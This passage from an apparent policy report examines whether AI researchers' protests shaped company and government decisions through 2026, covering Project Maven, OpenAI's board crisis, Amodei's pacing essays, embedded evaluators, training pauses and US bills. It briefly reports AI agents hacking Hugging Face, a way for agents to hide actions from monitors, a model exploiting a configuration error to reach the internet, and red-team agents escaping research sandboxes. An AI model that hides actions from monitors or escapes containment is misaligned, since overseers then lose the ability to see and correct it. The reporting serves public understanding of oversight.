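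Evaluators also need protection when they reveal, for example, that a company has published only its favourable test results. Because they work for a separate organisation, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would normally stop the company from retaliating by ending that organisation's access to its models. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. The Supreme Court set a precedent for this when it ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a listed company's contractors.

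Disclosures to journalists are a harder case. The US Constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not private employers, so it wouldn't stop Nora's company from firing her for giving an interview. Companies have a good argument against protecting such interviews, because nobody can undo publication and a reporter may not be able to tell which details would help a hacker.

The EU allows public disclosure in some cases, for instance if an authority has received a report and failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public. Member states have implemented this differently, and often treat public disclosure as a last resort. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the federal bill, which would apply when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Such a rule would have to work quickly to help Nora much,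 because the European feedback deadline is normally three months and her company might finish testing the model in three weeks.

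## Have AI companies changed course because of researchers' protests?

AI companies have sometimes done what protesting researchers wanted, usually in part and sometimes only for a few years. It is harder to show that the protests caused these changes. Judging that requires knowing what the researchers asked for, what the company changed and when, and what else could have led to the change.

The hardest question is whether a protest caused the change. Suppose a company has a 40% chance of dropping a project without a staff protest and a 60% chance with one. If it drops the project after a protest, the chance that the protest made the difference is only one in three, because 40 of every 60 such companies would have dropped it anyway. A protest can't have caused a decision that executives had already made, but a change that comes soon after a protest may still have another cause. Some influence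 also goes unseen, because a manager who expects a petition may quietly abandon a plan before anyone hears of it.

### Scarce labour and recognised expertise

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) traced AI researchers' influence to companies' need for their hard-to-replace labour and to their recognised expertise. Estimates of the world's supply of AI specialists ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, and people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Executives and officials listened to researchers because of their expertise, much as governments had listened to nuclear scientists about arms control.

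In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply.

Belfield expected both kinds of power to come under strain. Universities were training many more specialists, and a larger community that no longer met at the same few conferences might agree on less. Non-disclosure agreements already limited what people could say. He also expected experts' opinions to count for less as AI became an ordinary political issue.

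In his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei describes how competition for recruits passes pressure from one AI company to another. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an obvious reason to believe this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic may praise its practices to seem like a good fit, which would mislead the rival about why it lost them.

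AI that does research should eventually weaken researchers' bargaining power, but it may strengthen it first. Suppose AI does 55% of a company's research work twelve times as fast as people could, and people do the other 45% at their old speed. The human part then takes up about 91% of the total time, since 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 0.91, so a strike would stop almost all the research. If AI did 99% of the work at the same speed, the human part would take up only about 11% of the time, and the company could probably find a few loyal people to do it.

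OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so staff who hope to use their scarcity as leverage may have only a few years to do so. Their expertise should stay useful for longer, because a government or a court would still want to hear from people with inside knowledge of the systems.

### Google's promise about weapons

The protest against Project Maven is the clearest success. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. In April about 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but not other work for the military.

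Google met one request in full and the other in part within about two months. Bad publicity also contributed to the decision, but the employees had generated much of it. The contract was small for a company of Google's size, so giving it up cost it little. Belfield also points out that Google depends on the goodwill of ordinary users, unlike Palantir, which sells mostly to large clients.

Other protests that year had more mixed results. In October, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, but said this was partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end a rule forcing staff to settle disputes in private arbitration, but only for full-time employees and not for contractors, whom Google could replace more easily.

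In February 2025 Google deleted its promises about weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help support national security. No employee protest reversed the change.

By 2025, Google's employees had lost some of their power to influence the company. In 2023 Google cut about 12,000 jobs, which weakened employees' threats to quit. In 2024 it fired about 50 people after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter that year asking the company to end its military contracts, but it kept them. By 2025 rivals were also selling AI to armed forces, so a researcher who objected had fewer places to go.

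The Maven protest kept Google out of some weapons work for almost seven years, but the project continued with other contractors. Google had promised to stay out of that work, but it could withdraw the promise with a blog post because nobody outside the company could enforce it.

### The pause that did not happen

The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause is the clearest failure. No leading company stopped training. In May, less than two months after the letter, Google announced that it was training a model called Gemini to compete with GPT-4, and in July Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, publicly launched his own AI company.

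In April 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This is weak evidence that the protests changed the company's course, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 only the month before and had its own reasons to wait. In the same conversation, Altman criticised the open letter calling for a pause.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the first of his two essays, Amodei argues that a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He writes that studying how to align them would have been like learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research but a weaker case against the whole letter, since companies and governments could have spent the six months working out how to check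 on one another, which they still can't do.

### The staff who brought back Sam Altman

Employees had their greatest influence in November 2023, when they opposed the OpenAI directors who were supposed to restrain the company. The nonprofit board dismissed Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By the middle of the week, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

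The staff's threat to leave worked because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they could go together without looking for work, and because the company would have been worth very little without its researchers. Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return, but the staff's threat made it almost impossible for the board to refuse.

Money probably affected how many people signed. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the sale might have collapsed without Altman. Loyalty and the board's failure to explain itself mattered too.

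According to OpenAI, a law firm that later reviewed the dismissal concluded that worries about safety or the pace of development had not caused it, so the staff's response wasn't simply a vote against safety. But the board's structure had given the directors the right to put OpenAI's mission above its profits, and the staff showed that in practice the directors couldn't remove a popular chief executive. Belfield describes how much power researchers have, and this episode shows that they may use it to protect their company's growth.

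### OpenAI's restructuring

Former employees cannot protest by refusing to work, so in 2025 they relied on their expertise. OpenAI had announced in December 2024 that it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider the public good as well as profit. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have kept a stake but lost control.

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against the plan, explaining how much the nonprofit's control had mattered to staff. Later that month former employees, including some of the twelve, joined Geoffrey Hinton, law professors and others in signing *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge. The attorneys general could block the plan because they supervise charities in the states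 where OpenAI is based and incorporated.

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It credited talks with the two attorneys general and advice from civic leaders. The campaigners got less than they wanted when OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the new company's directors, but it owns only about 26% of the shares, and OpenAI dropped its limits on investors' profits.

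The former employees were one influence among several. Musk was suing, a coalition of Californian charities had objected, and the attorneys general had begun asking questions before the letter appeared. Unlike the others, the former employees gave first-hand testimony that OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to recruit them. Their testimony mattered because the two attorneys general had the legal power to act on it.

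### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He argued that companies had to slow the growth of their models' abilities because AI's growing ability to build better AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

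The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier AI company gives outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

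Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. For the third, Amodei listed several levels of ambition, from banning clearly dangerous uses to a broad slowdown or temporary halt. He thought that last level was unlikely soon because countries might cheat, according to 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*.

The essay went further than the July staff letter, which had asked only for tools that might be used later, but it fell short of what some employees were asking for in private. That week, AI workers urged their top executives to pause development until they had better safeguards, according to six people quoted in a *New York Times* report that The Irish Times republished. Amodei said that pacing does not mean stopping training, and in November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

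Other executives agreed quickly. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks and promised evaluators the same access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Hassabis also supported the effort. In July, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that he had already proposed an international body to set standards for new models.

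Musk replied "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a much weaker promise than slowing research, because if the danger comes from AI that builds better AI, a model that a company keeps for its own researchers may be as dangerous as one it sells.

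### What evaluators may see and publish

Embedded evaluators are the most concrete result of the autumn. On 15 October Anthropic gave six people from METR laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Employees may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about a few subjects. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it cannot veto what METR publishes. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

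OpenAI had tried something similar earlier. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two researchers found, among other things, a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. All four publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

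The table compares three of these arrangements. The details of Apollo's come from thezvi and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Apollo at OpenAI, announced in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Two | Six, for four months |
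| Contact with staff | As with a colleague, outside a few subjects | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Publication | No approval needed | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports; anything learned from staff needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| What the company may remove | Customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
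| May evaluators discuss the removals? | Yes, and say whether they were justified | Not independently | Yes, they may explain how removals affect their conclusions |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms are narrower. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

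The approved list matters because it could keep an evaluator from learning about problems. An evaluator who could talk to anyone, or read staff messages, might have heard the two employees' reported warning about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's terms are better, but even a narrow category can cover a lot. In METR's report on its research, for instance, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi concludes that both companies' promises have "not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because the companies have real secrets to protect.

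Researchers' protests are only one possible cause of these agreements. OpenAI's pilot began a week before the staff letter and seven weeks before Coxon resigned, so neither can have caused it. Anthropic had been building up its system of outside evaluators since 2025. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the US government that includes independent assessments, and OpenAI said its November programme supported that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The idea of outside access did not come from the protests, though they may have made the access broader or brought it about earlier.

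### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused some training at least twice since July. The first pause, announced in August, was the two-week halt to reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it did smaller runs to check how the models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also restricted models in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI gave as its reasons the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its Astra models might have reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability.

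OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. The new precautions also required staff to pause that activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

The second pause was shorter but broader. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed on 1 October, but the public did not learn of the restart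 until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

So both pauses on training have ended. OpenAI has probably restarted the large run it put on hold in August, or soon will, since METR's November assignment is to study the company's largest run.

These were real interruptions, and outsiders had often said that no company would accept one while its rivals kept going. But OpenAI stopped only until it had fixed particular weaknesses, whereas the researchers who want a slowdown want time for alignment research that could take years. In August the company also gave other models much of the computing power it took from Astra.

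### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposed a law and listed steps Anthropic had already taken. The company had delayed pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

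Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of a change in policy than OpenAI's pauses, each of which followed a specific failure. He called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to METR's latest trend, the length of the tasks that models can handle grows by about 30% in six weeks.

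Anthropic also adopted a waiting period to limit the speed of self-improvement. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) could hardly believe how short this was. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's first essay to an offer to slow to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, he revised that figure to 85 km/h.

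The arithmetic mostly supports him. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would take Anthropic to a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Both figures are upper limits, because older models would keep doing research during each wait. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is therefore useful mainly as a trial of the longer wait, which the company has not imposed on itself.

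Releases did not visibly slow either, though the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all supported pacing in September. Anthropic updated its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and on 18 November Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model in about five weeks, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

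This is less damning than it looks, because a company may have begun training a November model long before September. The next six months of releases will be a better test, but companies can slow their releases without slowing their research. Michael Parekh's *AI: The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026) cites a 24 November Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their best internal models could be safely released, and that some were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If companies did this, progress would appear to the public to slow while the internal models kept improving, and embedded evaluators would be among the few outsiders able to notice.

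### Would a slowdown favour the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, raised the usual objection to Amodei's proposals, that large companies can afford many lawyers and so would end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei discussed aligning AI at length without addressing how to align the officials who would control it.

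The second complaint is stronger. If a regulator can stop companies from training models, a government could use that power to punish a company it disliked. Amodei has elsewhere proposed limiting such powers to a few specific dangers and guarding against political favouritism, but a future government might remove those safeguards.

Whether a limit favours incumbents depends on how it works. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead of a rival, and a law makes everyone progress at half speed. The rival would need a year to reach the leader's present level, so the law would favour the leader by letting it sell a better product for six months longer. But Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If Congress wrote its longer wait the same way, the leader would have to stop while the rival caught up.

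Argil would not have to obey rules written for frontier companies anyway. Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. A company that wanted rules to shield it would ask for the opposite. Anthropic also delayed its own model eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had strong reason to impress investors and Google and OpenAI were releasing theirs.

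### Protest or the Hugging Face incident?

The Hugging Face incident explains OpenAI's August pause better than any protest. The July letter contained no request for a pause, and the company tied its decision to the breach and to Astra's abilities. The September pause began about twelve days after Coxon's thread, but a model had just reached the internet, which would have been enough reason to pause.

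Amodei's essay is harder to explain. He gives two reasons for changing his mind, faster progress and the incident, and staff pressure is not one of them. Anthropic had also called earlier in the year for the ability to slow down. But executives seldom admit to giving in to employees. By 12 September the incident had been public for more than seven weeks, and the essay appeared at the end of the week in which staff were urging executives to pause. METR's analysis of the incident, which Amodei cites, had come out only on 26 August, so he may have needed time to read it and write. The most likely explanation is that the incident changed his mind, and the protest affected when he said so and how much attention he got.

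Comparing companies gives a little more evidence, since all of them saw the same incident and the same letter. By one count, Anthropic's staff signed the July statement at about three times the rate of OpenAI's staff and five times the rate of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic has since made the broadest commitments, and OpenAI has paused twice. Google does not appear to have announced a comparable pause, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta, where few people had signed the statement. This pattern is what one would expect if staff pressure worked, but it could have other explanations. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they hired anyone, and they attracted employees who shared their fears. OpenAI had the most reason to pause because its own agents had escaped.

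Protest and the incident were partly connected causes. From the company's first disclosure, the incident could have passed for an ordinary security failure. METR and Redwood's investigation helped to show that it was more serious, and employees at several companies questioned whether they could control their own systems. Amodei drew a similar lesson and told every frontier AI company to act as if the incident had been its own. In this case, researchers had influence through their expertise, without threatening to leave.

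Altman promised access for evaluators on the same day that Amodei's essay came out, which suggests that Altman was responding to a competitor as much as to his own staff. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may eventually reveal internal messages that show what executives were most worried about that week.

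## Have governments acted on researchers' warnings?

Since 2023, governments have responded to researchers' warnings with a summit, a few laws and many proposals. None of the American or British measures yet requires a company to slow down. Politicians also had other reasons to act, including hacks of companies and anger among voters.

In the table, influence is "documented" if officials cited researchers as a reason or drew on their recommendations. It is "plausible" if officials had heard the warnings and the timing fits, but something else could explain the decision. "Coincidence" means the decision came before the warnings or clearly had another cause.

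| Decision or proposal | Researchers' influence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Documented | Its main product, a British testing institute, is still at work |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Plausible | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Documented, on both sides | The governor vetoed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Documented | In force |
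| Frontier Act, July 2026 | Coincidence with the July staff letter; plausible in a later rewrite | In the House, with one author revising it |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Plausible | No agreed bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Documented | In committee; Sanders plans to revive it in January |
| White House accord and task force, autumn 2026 | Plausible, mostly through executives | Accord voluntary; task force still to report |
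| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Coincidence with the September protests | Continuing |
| New York City bills | Plausible in the drafting, documented at the hearing | No sign of a final vote |
| "Manchester Compact" | Plausible | A British proposal for 2027 |

### A summit and an executive order

The day after the one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, told the public that the government was looking at the risk carefully. He quoted the statement in full in a speech that October, and a week later he hosted ministers and executives at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

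Few later decisions have been so clearly linked to a researchers' statement, though Sunak had also heard the same warning from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom he met a few days before the statement came out. But he said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, and the declaration was not binding. The most durable result was Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which hires researchers to test frontier models.

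In October 2023, two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had testified to the Senate that July, so researchers may well have influenced the order. But the White House had been working on AI with companies for months, and its deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told reporters that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had given Biden more to worry about.

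Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden issued it. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

### How California's first bill failed and its second passed

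In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener tried to put stronger rules into state law. His bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a company whose failure to do so led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

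Researchers were divided over the bill. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported it, and the nonprofit behind the extinction statement helped sponsor it through its political arm. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image database helped start the boom in neural networks, also opposed it. Li argued that the bill would make developers responsible for what others did with their models, and so discourage them from sharing models with universities and small companies. She also had an interest in the outcome, because Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in her start-up.

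Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked Li and two other experts to lead a working group on what California should do instead. Companies, investors and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi had also pressed him to veto the bill, so Li's arguments may not have been decisive, but they had at least as much effect on him as Hinton's did.

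In June 2025, the group recommended that companies publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 dropped the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and broad liability for catastrophes. It requires companies to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

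The law California's researchers got therefore mainly requires disclosure. That was a sensible first step if officials didn't yet know enough to set good standards, because incident reports will help them write better ones. But if they already knew enough to require an audit, California gave in and delayed that requirement by at least a year.

### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Congress had several AI safety proposals to consider by autumn 2026. They differ greatly in how easily the government could stop a model.

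| Proposal | Who could act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal department | Development stops until its rules exist; each advanced model then needs approval |
| Frontier Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate draft | The federal government | A model that officials judge unsafe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | After certain catastrophic incidents |
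| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from specified causes |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act on 23 July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the bill would create an office in the Commerce Department to license independent organisations to assess AI companies. The staff petition on pacing appeared five days later, so it can't have prompted the bill. OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had hacked Hugging Face came only days before the bill, which is too detailed to have been drafted in that time.

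The disclosure more plausibly explains the AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) notes that they introduced it days after the incident became public.

Changes proposed to the Frontier Act since then reflect researchers' concerns more clearly. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is adding disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Her version would also override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The bill could then address recursive self-improvement, the danger insiders talk about most, but it would lose its leading Republican.

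### The Senate talks

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced an AI safety bill in 2023, and in September 2026 they were revising it with Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the commerce committee. Two days after Coxon resigned, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Senators from two parties do not usually write a bill in two days, so the resignation probably added urgency to work already under way.

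The next day, however, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

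That combination gives both sides a reason to hesitate. Companies get one national rule instead of fifty state ones, but the federal government gains the power to stop their products. Supporters of California's law get a stronger federal power, though its effect depends on whether officials are willing to use it.

The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). No vote appears to have followed. In November, Cruz spoke of finding "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

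### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed going much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to build superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules.

Walker (2026) reported Sanders's plan for the bill in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted his thread, although many people connected the bill with Coxon. In August, Sanders had already cited the July petition when he demanded that companies stop. When he announced the bill, he said that "scientists have been clear" about the threat, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. He read more into the petition than its signatories had written,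 but they still influenced him.

A few insiders endorsed the bill while still in their jobs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and objected to gambling on the result. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, thought the current path would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes both. Endorsing the bill was a bigger step than signing the July petition, because the bill could send people in their industry to prison for up to 20 years.

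The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a system during the pause, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Taken literally, this could also stop a company from retraining a model to remove a dangerous flaw. Safety researchers would want an exception for repairs, but companies would want to classify as much of their work as possible under it.

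Defining superintelligence is harder still. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some people would say today's best models already do. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a human tries to shut the system down. The ban might cover existing models if meeting any one of these were enough, but if a system had to meet all of them, developers might come very close to building a banned system before anyone could tell.

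Neither the Senate nor the House version has left committee. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to bring this one back in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*

### From "hoax" to task force

On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to suspect the executives, but it is also one of the better reasons to think they were sincere.

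Eight days later at the United Nations, Trump rejected international regulation and said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in". He seemed not to know that the word had a specific meaning, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He then ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they had written "artificial intelligence", so official documents now use almost the same term for an ordinary chatbot and for the technology Sanders wants to ban.

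Thune thought Trump was more flexible than he sounded. He said that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to put controls on their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of the board. Trump praised them for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient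 auditor and still comply.

The accord reflects the summer's hacking incidents more clearly than any researcher's warning. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for companies to ensure that their models don't break into systems in unintended ways, and three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of that kind. Researchers probably had an indirect effect, since they had persuaded some of the executives present and spent years developing the outside evaluations that the accord calls for.

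Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) quotes its purpose as ensuring that America "continues to lead the World". Its reported charter includes one question that matters to researchers, which is whether companies should have to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. The group has 120 days to report, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began on 4 October.

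In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). His tone had softened since September, but he had not accepted any rule that a company could be punished for breaking.

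The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has been more forceful. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the commission's inquiry began in the summer, before the September resignations. The commission has sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, and has demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It is using its long-standing power to punish unfair or deceptive practices. It could use that power against a company that lied about its monitoring, but probably not against one that was open about building superintelligence as fast as it could. The inquiry was still open in early December.

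### The New York City Council hearing

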